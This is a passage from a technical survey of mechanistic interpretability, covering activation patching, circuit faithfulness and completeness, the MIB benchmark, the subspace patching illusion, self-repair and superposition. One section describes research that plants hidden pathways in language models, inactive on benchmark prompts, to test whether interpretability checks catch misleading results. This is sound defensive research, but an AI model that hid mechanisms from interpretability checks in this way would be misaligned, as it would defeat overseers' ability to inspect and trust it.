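In the earlier example of the activation (a, b), the two entries are always equal but only a affects the output. Patching along the diagonal between a and b changes the verb as completely as patching along a, even though the change to b has no effect on the output. A full effect therefore shows that a mediator includes something the model uses, but not whether the model uses all of it.

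### From components to circuits

Most behaviours involve many components, so researchers look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that they propose as carrying out the behaviour. To test one, they ablate sets of components together. Let m(C) be the average logit difference when only the circuit C is left intact, m(M) that of the full model, and m(∅) that of the model with every candidate component ablated. Arora and colleagues use two measures:

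faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it reproduces the behaviour alone, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model produces none of it. Despite the name, lower completeness is better. If m(M) is 4, m(∅) is −2, and the circuit alone gives 3.4, its faithfulness is 5.4/6 = 0.9. If the model without the circuit gives 1, completeness is 3/6 = 0.5, so half of the behaviour does not need the circuit.

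Both measures are needed because a circuit that is missing a head can still score perfectly on one of them. In the OR model, a circuit containing only head A has a perfect faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because B can produce the behaviour without A. In the AND model, the same circuit has a perfect completeness of 0, but its faithfulness is also 0. Only the circuit with both heads scores perfectly on both measures in both models. In a real model, GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating all 144 heads reduced performance on indirect-object identification by less than ablating just the 26 heads of a published circuit, which would make that circuit's completeness negative.

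The scores also depend on the type of ablation, and changing it can reverse the ranking of methods for finding circuits (*CircuitKIT*, 2026). In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They measured faithfulness by how close a circuit's output probabilities were to the full model's, and checked it against how often the circuit gave the model's answer on new prompts. For circuits from four automated methods, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score matched fewer answers in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method. Some disagreement is expected, because a small shift in probability can change the answer when two options are close. For altered versions of a published circuit that compares years, the rate of disagreement was 4 per cent under resample ablation and 53 per cent under zero ablation. This comparison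 somewhat favours resampling, because the check on new prompts also used it.

### What the benchmarks have found

Until recently, researchers mostly tested new methods on their own choice of tasks and measures. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods using the same measures on four tasks: indirect-object identification, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. It measures the faithfulness of circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the model's connections to all of them, and summarises the results in two scores. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best.

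Causal methods did much better than chance. On indirect-object identification in Qwen-2.5, random circuits had a CMD of 0.72 (lower is better), while EAP-IG, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection, scored 0.02. Information flow routes, a method without interventions, scored 0.69. Actually patching each connection, instead of estimating the effect, scored 0.49, although on GPT-2 it had scored 0.02 and matched the best methods. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that testing connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many change together. They also trained a model to contain a known circuit. On that model, exact patching had an AUROC of 0.28, compared with 0.44 for random guessing and 0.81 for the best method.

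A shared task later that year brought modest gains. One team combined the scores of several methods, which raised CPR for GPT-2 on indirect-object identification from 1.85 with EAP-IG to 2.43. Another team discarded connections whose estimated effect changed sign between samples of the data, and did especially well on CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) concluded that no method was clearly best, because the ranking depended on the measure.

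This dependence is clearer in the next method to take first place, MAttr, which Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Matryoshka attribution*. MAttr learns an importance score for every component by gradient descent, so that the top-ranked ones preserve the right answer when the others are patched. Its average CPR was 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the circuits favour the right answer much more strongly than the model does. This can happen when they leave out components that work against that answer. *Matryoshka attribution* itself criticises CPR for allowing this, and for giving most of the weight to large circuits.

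CMD penalises such overshooting, and using it reverses the result. *Slaying the Hydra* introduced a rival method, JuntaLearner, which patches components in sets and learns which sets matter most. Across the benchmark's twelve combinations of model and task, the sum of 1 − CMD was 9.1 for JuntaLearner and 1.0 for MAttr's published circuits, out of a possible 12.

In a separate test on five tasks, including agreement, Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured how much of the behaviour disappeared when they patched the circuit itself. On a scale with a maximum of 1 and extra weight for small circuits, JuntaLearner with one fixed configuration per model scored 0.65, exact patching of single heads 0.64 and MAttr 0.55. Their faithfulness scores were 0.59, 0.59 and 0.58. When the team subtracted the damage that the same patches did to other tasks, the patching scores fell to 0.48, 0.47 and 0.36.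 On these measures, the newest methods therefore had little or no advantage over patching heads one by one, and part of what every method found was shared by several tasks.

The other half of the benchmark tests how well methods locate where a model stores a particular variable, such as the country of a named city. Each method selects part of an activation, and it succeeds when swapping that part between prompts changes the answer as a simple algorithm predicts. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions from examples of the expected answers, did best overall. For the country variable in Gemma-2, its success rate averaged over layers was 57 per cent. The rate was 53 per cent for selecting individual entries of the raw vector and 49 per cent for selecting sparse-autoencoder features, the same as for swapping the whole vector.

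In the shared task, adding a non-linear step to DAS raised the country score in Llama-3.1 from 58 to 70 per cent. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible method of this kind might find variables that the model doesn't have, much as a powerful probe can learn a task itself. In the original benchmark, no method found good evidence that models use a "carry the one" variable in two-digit addition, and the results for Gemma-2 were at chance. These low scores could mean that the methods missed the variable or that the models add in some other way.

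## How interventions on vectors can mislead

All these scores rest on the assumption that the edited model still works the way the unedited one does. An edit may switch on a computation that the model never uses on ordinary text, or switch off one that another component then takes over. In both cases the change in output is real, but it does not show how the model normally produces the behaviour.

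### Activations that the model never produces

Patching can create an unnatural activation, one that no prompt produces, even when every value in it comes from a natural activation. Suppose an activation has two entries and always lies within a distance of 1 from the origin, and both (1, 0) and (0, 1) can occur. Patching only the first entry of (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin, so no prompt produces it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that patching enough pairs of natural activations will eventually create an unnatural one unless the natural activations fill a box aligned with the axes. The paper also found that edited activations differed measurably from natural ones with each of three methods: adding the average difference between two classes, substituting a sparse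 autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching along the directions that DAS learns.

A whole vector copied from another prompt is one the model actually produced, but the other token positions still hold values from the original prompt, so the combination may be unnatural. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, report that patching two words of a film review in Pythia-410M moved the output about 20 per cent further than replacing the entire prompt did.

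Such departures do no harm if later layers ignore them. Grant and colleagues constructed a small network to show how they can mislead. Inputs of class A produce the activation (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B produce (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). One unit in the next layer computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

which is 0 for all four. The average of A minus the average of B is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit's output rises to 0.5. That alone changes the network's answer from B to A, although the unit plays no part when the network classifies a real A.

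One safeguard is to measure how far an edited activation lies from natural ones. The library *reward-lens* does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how widely natural activations vary in each direction. It flags a patch if the distance is above 2, and labels a flagged patch "pernicious" if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in output. Neither rule is convincing. If the distance covers all of a 768-dimensional vector, an ordinary activation has a distance of about √768, or 28, so the first rule would flag it. And a patch that works through the model's normal mechanism will usually have a large effect too.

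*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested such safeguards by adding hidden pathways to four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she". The pathways stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models behaved as before, but some interventions could activate them. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

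Distance from the nearest natural activation did not identify the misleading successes. Its AUROC was between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, so successes through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to natural activations than genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway can alter the decision after a small change, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. On the agreement task, the AUROC never exceeded 0.62. The AUROC for Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.28 to 0.82, depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

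Liu and Chen got better results by looking at later layers. They reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron's activation at the final position within the range it takes on natural prompts with the same answer. If this weakens the preference for that answer, the preference depended on activations outside those ranges. The test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, but only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when just the combination of values was unusual.

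Researchers can also train the intervention to stay closer to natural activations. Grant and colleagues averaged natural activations that had the properties the edited one was supposed to have, and penalised DAS for straying from that average. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. They caution that this reduces the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not remove it. One reason, from Liu and Chen's results, is that closeness at the edited layer is a poor guide to what happens afterwards. Liu and Chen therefore penalised unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, their penalty cut the share of DAS successes that relied mainly on easily detected pathways from nearly all to under 5 per cent. The penalty failed when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the genuine signal. DAS then succeeded less often,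 but at least 92 per cent of the remaining successes still came from planted pathways.

It is less clear how often this happens in unmodified models. With standard interventions, at most 0.8 per cent of successes relied heavily on neurons outside their usual ranges. This suggests that such cases are rare, since the same test caught 80 to 94 per cent of them when Liu and Chen had planted them. But the test caught at most 2.6 per cent of the cases in which each neuron stayed within its usual range and only the combination was unusual. Qwen2.5-7B was also a possible exception. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions in that model, 49 of the 154 successes on agreement relied on out-of-range activity.

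### The subspace patching illusion

Patching a single direction can create an unnatural activation that gives exactly the expected answer. Suppose an activation has two entries, (p, q). The first is 1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one, but nothing later in the model depends on it. The second could affect the verb, but it is 0 on every prompt. The rest of the model handles agreement, so the logit difference between "are" and "is" is

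d = 2 + 4q for a plural prompt, and d = −2 + 4q for a singular one.

To patch along the diagonal u = (1, 1)/√2, we subtract the plural activation (1, 0) from the singular one (−1, 0), which gives (−2, 0). The component of this difference along u is (−1, −1). Adding it to the plural activation gives (0, −1). This changes d from 2 to −2, the same value as for a singular prompt, so the verb changes from plural to singular.

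Patching p alone would have left d at 2, because nothing depends on p. Patching q alone would also have left d at 2, because q is 0 in both runs. The diagonal combines an entry that tracks grammatical number with an entry that can change the verb, so the patch converts the difference in p into a change in q. Patching the whole activation gives (−1, 0) and leaves d at 2.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) called this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and argued that it is probably common in MLP layers. Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity therefore have no effect on the MLP's output, but directions among them can still correlate with a concept.

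They tested this on indirect-object identification, where earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing. They used DAS to find one direction for the order of the two names in that MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much patching along each direction reduced the preference for the correct name, as a percentage of the original logit difference. A value above 100 means the average preference reversed.

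| What they patched | Layer-8 MLP, % | Residual stream, % |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7 | 140.7 |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 127.5 |
| Whole vector | −8 | 123.6 |

When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the MLP direction that cannot influence the MLP's output, most of the effect disappeared. Patching the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the original answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks, but the part removed in that case was only the part that three important attention heads do not use. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, through which all information at a token position must pass, and checking which components write to a direction and which use it.

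In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" because they think the effects it describes reflect how a network spreads information across its activations. They also question the evidence, since the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues consider the shift in logits more informative, because several components often contribute to one signal, and three components with effects of this size could together reverse the answer.

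Wu and colleagues object on technical grounds that removing a direction's disconnected part, the part that cannot affect the output, can make a genuine direction look illusory. They use a toy network from the original paper, which turns an input x into h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The direction (0, 0, 1) carries the value of x to the output, and patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gives 5, the correct output. Removing the disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this shorter vector gives only 1.8.

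However, this result depends on the vector's length. Patching along a direction normally requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the output to 5. Rescaling therefore removes Wu and colleagues' objection in this network, although they state that it would strengthen it. The example doesn't support the test either. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also gives 5 after the same two steps. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP's output has 768 dimensions.

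The two sides also disagree more deeply about what counts as a part of the model. Makelov and colleagues concede that, in the toy network, a rotation of the hidden layer makes the "illusory" direction the meaningful one. In the two-entry example, patching along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, gives (0, 1) and raises d from 2 to 6. One could therefore say that the activation contains two causes of the verb, with effects of −4 and +4, which normally cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this kind of explanation unlikely for the MLP, because DAS found an even stronger direction after they replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper by Makelov and colleagues.

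Tanyel and Ayvaz have since treated the question as one of measurement. They compare the effect of patching each learned direction with the effect of patching the whole vector at the same place, which requires no training. To a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as −4 and +4 add up to 0 above. So a part can have a larger effect than the whole only when the rest moves the output back. The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects, so DAS tends to find such parts.

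The first test used the last residual-stream vector, where patching the whole vector has exactly the same effect as replacing the prompt. Distributed alignment search (DAS) exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. On agreement prompts that differed only in number, the medians were 1.20 to 2.14 times the effect of replacing the prompt. When DAS was trained to match that effect, instead of being rewarded for a larger one, the median difference was 3.0 per cent.

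At earlier layers of six small models, DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole vector at 16,489 of 18,221 places. At 4,300 of those places, patching the whole vector had no detectable positive effect, either alone or together with another part of the sentence. The median DAS effect at these 4,300 places was 4 per cent of the effect of replacing the prompt, but a researcher who looked only at DAS results could have counted them as part of the model's mechanism.

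By this standard, even the score in Makelov and colleagues' successful case is somewhat inflated, since the learned direction in the residual stream scored 140.7 per cent and the whole vector 123.6 per cent. The direction is not illusory, because most of its effect survived the removal of the disconnected part. But its higher score is not evidence that it isolates the order of the names more cleanly than the whole vector does.

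### Compensation for an ablated component

Ablation can make an important component look unimportant if another component compensates for its loss. Suppose one attention head adds 3 to the logit difference between the right verb and the wrong one, and the rest of the model adds 1, for a total of 4. A backup head adds nothing while the first head is working, but adds 2.5 when the first head is ablated. Ablating the first head therefore lowers the total only to 3.5. The measured effect is 0.5, although the head normally supplies three quarters of the logit difference.

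When one component of a language model is patched, normally inactive components can take over. McGrath and colleagues demonstrated this behaviour, often called self-repair, in large language models in 2023. As Makelov and colleagues summarise the result, patching a whole component can therefore produce false negatives. In a more recent example, the name mover heads in GPT-2 small had a small measured effect until Vaidyanathan and colleagues stopped later components from compensating.

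The small measured effect correctly indicates that the model can produce the behaviour without those heads, but it is misleading as a measure of whether they normally produce it. Holding the backups fixed answers that second question better. However, in the example above, it creates a state in which the first head is missing and the backup has not responded, which never happens when the model runs freely after an ablation. Liu and Chen's test for hidden pathways has the same problem. Restricting later neurons to their usual ranges can cause changes further on, so Liu and Chen warn that the test may overstate how far a decision depended on unusual activity.

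A component can also have little effect alone because the information is spread over several components, as in the earlier example where the model needed both heads. Wu and colleagues trained DAS on single attention heads in layer 8 of GPT-2 small to find the order of the names, but patching any one head changed no answers. Patching the two heads that earlier work had identified as important together succeeded in less than 20 per cent of cases, while patching one direction in the residual stream after that layer succeeded in about 70 per cent. For the name itself, they had to patch up to 11 of the 12 heads in layer 9 to get close to the best result.

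### Effects that do not carry over

An intervention may have a real effect only on the prompts where researchers measured it. Tan and colleagues (2024) found that steering vectors are unreliable across prompts. Muratore and Mathis cite that result, along with work from 2025 and 2026, as evidence that locating a variable and controlling it are distinct capabilities. The probing results described earlier also support this distinction, because pushing along an accurate probe's direction often had no measurable effect.

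Part of the explanation is geometric. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured the angle between two directions at the last layer. The first is the average difference between the two classes' activations, and the second is the direction along which a small push changes the output most. The median angle was 79.7 degrees, so a small push along the first direction moves the output only about 18 per cent as far as an equal push along the second (cos 79.7° ≈ 0.18).

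A researcher can compensate by making the edit larger, but this makes unnatural states more likely. Liu and Chen trained DAS on unmodified models, then applied its edits to models with planted pathways, scaling them by factors between 0.2 and 4. For the more easily detected kinds of pathway, 39 to 63 per cent of the successful pronoun edits in the Pythia models relied mainly on the pathway, even though it was absent when DAS was trained.

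An edit that looks safe on one set of prompts can also have a different effect on another. Grant and colleagues added a third class, C, and an input representing the context to their small network. When that input is 0, the edit described earlier changes the answer from B to A, as intended. When it is 0.9, the unedited network still answers B, but the edited one answers C. This happens because the edit activates a unit that also contributes to the score for C, and the context input adds enough to make that score the highest. Ruling out such effects would require testing every possible context.

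Researchers trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on one group of classes in small synthetic networks, then tested it on another group that used the same underlying variables. Differences in how far the edited activations were from natural ones accounted for 73 per cent of the variance in accuracy on the new classes. The relationship may be weaker in language models, which can fail in far more ways. Still, the result suggests that checking for unnatural activations can help predict which results will transfer.

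Edits to stored facts show how little a successful intervention may reveal about location. ROME, a method that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes the output weights of one MLP so that the model gives a new answer to a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". The new weights are

W′ = W + abᵀ

where b determines which activations trigger the change and a determines what the MLP then adds to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues used a form of activation patching to choose where to edit. But Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that such edits can work even in layers where patching suggests the fact is not stored.

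Makelov and colleagues found that, in layers 20 to 35 of GPT2-XL, they could closely approximate ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction. They scored each change by the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that it achieved, so a score of 1 means the model is certain of the new answer. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the MLP's output, every score fell below 0.001. A ROME edit can therefore work by creating a new pathway through an MLP that had no role in recalling the fact. This does not make ROME less useful for changing answers, but it means that an edit's success does not show that the fact was stored in that MLP.

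Changing the answer to one prompt is also a narrow success. If a model really places the Eiffel Tower in Rome after an edit, it should give the same answer when the question is reworded, and it should say that the tower is in Italy. Makelov and colleagues cite two 2023 studies in which edits often failed to change logically related facts. Their own comparison with ROME used a score based on the edited answer, and they acknowledge that further tests are desirable.

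In a separate experiment on facts, they trained DAS on a single pair of prompts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may only force one particular answer. Testing on new examples would expose such a direction, but it does not remove every inflated effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that DAS usually still had a larger effect than patching the whole vector when tested on new pairs of the same kind, but the excess often disappeared when the new pairs had a different sentence structure.

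A circuit's faithfulness also depends on the type of ablation. Suppose a circuit adds 3 to the logit difference on plural prompts and −3 on singular ones, while a component outside it adds 1 on every prompt. The full model scores 4 on plural prompts. Under zero ablation, the circuit alone scores 3 and the fully ablated model scores 0, so faithfulness is (3 − 0)/(4 − 0) = 0.75. Under mean ablation, the outside component still adds 1, so the circuit scores 4 and the fully ablated model scores 1, which gives a faithfulness of (4 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1.

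Both scores are correct, but only zero ablation lowers the circuit's score for leaving out the constant. The gap can be much larger if the circuit needs the constant to work. If a neuron in the circuit doesn't activate without that input of 1, zero ablation can reduce faithfulness to 0 even though the circuit contains everything that distinguishes plural from singular. A difference in faithfulness between two published circuits may therefore be due only to how the researchers ablated the rest of the model.

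## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Even if an edit keeps the model close to its normal states and triggers no backup component, it can change more than the researcher intended. This happens if the model stores concepts along overlapping directions, because moving an activation along one direction also moves it along the others. Overlap is unavoidable if a model has more concepts than dimensions, as many researchers think language models do.

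### Three separate claims

The linear representation hypothesis is a claim about format. It holds that an activation is a weighted sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature:

h(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₙ(x)aₙ

Here aᵢ is the vector for feature i, and zᵢ(x) is how strongly the feature is present in the prompt x. Any vector can be written as a weighted sum of the coordinate axes, so this decomposition is not very informative without some restriction. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) therefore requires that only a few features are active on any one prompt. It proves that, if the features occur in enough combinations, any efficient alternative set must use at least twice as many features to describe some prompts.

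Superposition is the claim that a model represents more features than the activation has dimensions. A space of D dimensions can have at most D vectors at right angles to one another, so some of the feature vectors must overlap. Polysemanticity is a separate claim, that a single neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things.

The linear representation hypothesis does not imply superposition, because a model with few features could give each one its own perpendicular direction. Superposition, as researchers usually define it, assumes that the features in question have directions, but not that every concept in the network does, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*.

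Superposition in a layer of neurons implies that some neurons respond to more than one feature. If five features share four neurons, each feature has to affect at least one neuron, so at least two features must affect the same one. But neurons can also respond to more than one feature without superposition. Suppose two features in a layer of two neurons lie along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. Both neurons respond to both features, but the directions are perpendicular, and a rotation would give each feature its own neuron. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira et al., 2025) lists other causes of this overlap. Features can end up on the same neuron by accident during training, and noise in training can favour spreading each feature over several neurons.

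A neuron that responds to both legal text and recipes is therefore weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues note that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model. In late 2026, researchers began to dispute whether superposition explains such neurons in language models at all.

### The toy model

The standard demonstration comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, who trained networks small enough to inspect completely. Each input x is a list of n invented features. A feature is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into D dimensions, with D smaller than n, and then tries to restore it:

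h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The columns of W are the feature vectors. Multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each feature vector, so there is one reading per feature. The network then adds a bias b to each reading, and the ReLU function replaces negative results with 0. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the squared difference between x and x′, with each feature weighted by its importance.

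With five features of different importance and two dimensions, the number of features the network kept depended on how sparse they were. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it kept four, as two pairs of opposite vectors. At 90 per cent it kept all five, with their vectors arranged in a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never kept more features than it had dimensions, however sparse the features were.

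Shi and colleagues use an example with two features and one dimension to explain why a network might store more features than it has dimensions. Each feature is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network stores h = x₁ − x₂, then reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). Both readings are exact unless both features are present, when h is 0 and so are both readings. The expected squared error is therefore 2p². If the network instead stored only the first feature and always output 0 for the second, the error would be p. For features present 5 per cent of the time, sharing the dimension reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. This gain depends on the ReLU, because the best linear reading of h explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are.

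The arrangement also depends on which features occur together. In the toy model, features that never occurred together tended to get opposite vectors. Features that always occurred together got perpendicular vectors if there was room and neighbouring vectors otherwise. When there was very little room, the network merged such a pair into one direction, so an edit along that direction would change both features. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which made all features equally important, describes a partial phase of superposition in which the vectors overlap but the network still drops some features.

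Elhage and colleagues were unsure how much of this applies to real networks, and the evidence from language models is indirect. In a toy model with strong superposition, the error falls in proportion to 1/D. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in open language models in 2025, with the loss falling roughly as 1/D^0.91. That comparison treated tokens as the features and examined only the matrix that produces the logits, so it provides little evidence about the intermediate layers. Bereska and colleagues estimated the number of features per neuron inside Pythia-70M and found that it was highest in the early MLPs, but their count depends on a sparse autoencoder to propose the features.

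### What one edit does to other features

For three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is three vectors of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of the feature directions is −0.5, so raising feature 1 by 1 raises its own reading by 1 and lowers each of the other features' readings by 0.5. This effect on other readings is called interference.

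| Features present | Readings | Readings after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Features 1 and 2 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If one feature is present, the ReLU removes the interference and recovers the feature exactly. If two are present, each is recovered at half its true strength. If all three are equally strong, their vectors cancel, and no decoder could distinguish the result from an empty input.

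Suppose feature 1 marks legal text and feature 2 marks a plural subject. Later layers compute the logit difference between "are" and "is" as d = 4r₂ − 2, where r₂ is the reading of feature 2 after the ReLU. A plural subject in ordinary text gives r₂ = 1 and d = 2. To find out what the legal-text feature does, a researcher adds its vector w₁ to the activation, which lowers r₂ to 0.5 and d to 0. This effect is real, and legal text with a plural subject would also produce it. But it comes entirely from the overlap with the plural feature, and no later layer uses the legal-text reading to choose a verb. Someone who did not know about the plural feature's vector w₂ could easily infer that the model has a verb rule for legal English.

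Ablation has the same problem. With only the plural feature present, the activation is w₂, which has a reading of −0.5 for legal text. Removing the component along w₁ to ablate the legal-text feature lowers the plural reading from 1 to 0.75 and d from 2 to 1, even though the legal-text feature was absent. No edit can change one reading without changing another, because the three vectors add up to zero and so the three readings do too.

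Real models have much more room. The overlap between two random vectors of length 1 in D dimensions averages 0 and typically has a size of about 1/√D. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gives this size as about 0.02 for a small Llama model with 2,048 dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, the width of many models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, it is about 0.016.

One overlap of this size hardly matters, but many can add up. If 100 other features are active, each of size 1 and random sign, their contributions to any reading partly cancel and typically leave noise of √100/64, or about 0.16. If all the contributions had the same sign, they would total 100/64, or about 1.6, which is more than the reading of 1 from a feature that is actually active.

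Editing one feature by 1 shifts every other reading by about 0.016. Suppose the logit difference depends equally strongly on 10,000 of these readings, with random signs. Together, the unintended shifts would typically change it by √10,000/64, or about 1.6 times the intended effect. This estimate is pessimistic because it treats everything downstream as linear. Later neurons can block many small shifts, as the ReLU and a negative bias do in the toy model. Large edits weaken that protection because they cause larger shifts. Steering with ten times the vector, for example, shifts every other reading by about 0.16.

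The measured effect of editing one direction is therefore the intended effect plus the effects of everything that overlaps with that direction. A researcher who knew all the feature vectors could calculate these additional effects. In 4,096 dimensions, they could usually also design an edit that left up to 4,095 chosen readings unchanged. But when there are more features than dimensions, they cannot keep every other reading unchanged, and nobody has a complete list of a language model's features.

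### How many features fit

Interference limits how many features a model can store and still read. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) calculates this limit for linear probes. It distinguishes linear representation, in which the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe can recover each feature's value. Earlier work often treated the two as the same.

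Their setting has n features with values between −1 and 1, of which at most k are active at once. A single set of linear probes must recover every value to within ε, for every allowed combination. The number of dimensions this takes, ignoring constant factors and with ε fixed, is

sufficient: D of order k² log n

necessary: D of order (k²/log k) log(n/k)

The sufficient number of dimensions follows from adding up the interference between features. If no two feature vectors overlap by as much as ε/k, then k active features can add at most ε of interference to any reading. Random vectors can meet this condition once D is about 4k² ln n/ε². The necessary number is harder to derive because the probes need not point in the same directions as the feature vectors. Garg and colleagues show that with too few dimensions, some probe must respond noticeably to at least 2k other features. At least k of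 those responses have the same sign, and together they shift the reading by more than ε.

The number of features can thus grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but having more features active at once requires many more dimensions. With the random vectors, 4,096 dimensions are enough to read a million features to within 0.5 if no more than four are active. For 100 active features, the same construction needs about 2.2 million dimensions.

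This is consistent with the noise of 0.16 calculated earlier for 100 active features, because that figure is a typical error, whereas the guarantee also covers the rare combinations in which all the interference adds up. Even with noise of 0.16, about 1,400 of a million readings would be wrong by more than 0.5.

A non-linear decoder can work with far fewer dimensions. Classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that D of order k log(n/k) is enough if the decoder can search for the simplest set of features that explains the activation. Adding only a bias and a ReLU to each probe does not bring this benefit. Garg and colleagues ask whether a probe can always tell a present feature from an absent one, and a ReLU cannot put the probe's readings into a different order. In the toy model, the ReLU made sharing worthwhile by a different criterion,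 because it reduced the average error in the features' values.

The result assumes that the activation is exactly a weighted sum of feature vectors and that those vectors are the best possible ones, so it does not show that training finds such vectors. Storing a feature is also easier than computing with it. A following layer with 10,000 neurons takes only 10,000 readings, however many features the activation holds. According to Shi and colleagues, Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that for certain families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth and precision can compute at most on the order of D²/log D new features, far fewer than the exponential number it can store.

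The distinction between feature vectors and probes is another reason why pushing along an accurate probe's direction may not have the intended effect. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy", whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The probes that read them without interference are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25). Adding the vector for "cat" raises the "cat" reading by 1 and leaves the "happy" reading unchanged. Adding the probe for "cat" raises the "cat" reading by 1.56 but lowers the "happy" reading by 0.94. In extreme cases a feature's vector and its probe can be almost perpendicular, although they must nearly coincide if both have a length close to 1.

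### Concepts that are not single directions

All these calculations give each concept one direction, but the days of the week form a cycle, and no order along a line puts every day next to both its neighbours. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange the days in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

One can describe such a circle as a single two-dimensional concept or as seven features in superposition. If the days are evenly spaced, Monday's vector has an overlap of 0.62 with Tuesday's and −0.90 with Thursday's. By the toy model's standard this is severe interference, but the overlaps also reflect that Monday is closer to Tuesday than to Thursday. Shi and colleagues describe work by Prieto and colleagues (2026) in which toy models trained on correlated features formed similar circles, and the overlaps helped the models reconstruct the features. Examples like these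 are evidence against the claim that every concept has its own direction. Many concepts may still have one, and nobody knows how common the exceptions are.

A straight line between two points on a circle leaves the circle, which is a problem for steering. The midpoint between Monday and Thursday is more than three quarters of the way from the circle to its centre, where no day's activations lie. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the straight path with one that follows the curve. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?", averaged its layer-28 activations for each correct answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the activation with each of 50 points along each path and recorded the model's output.

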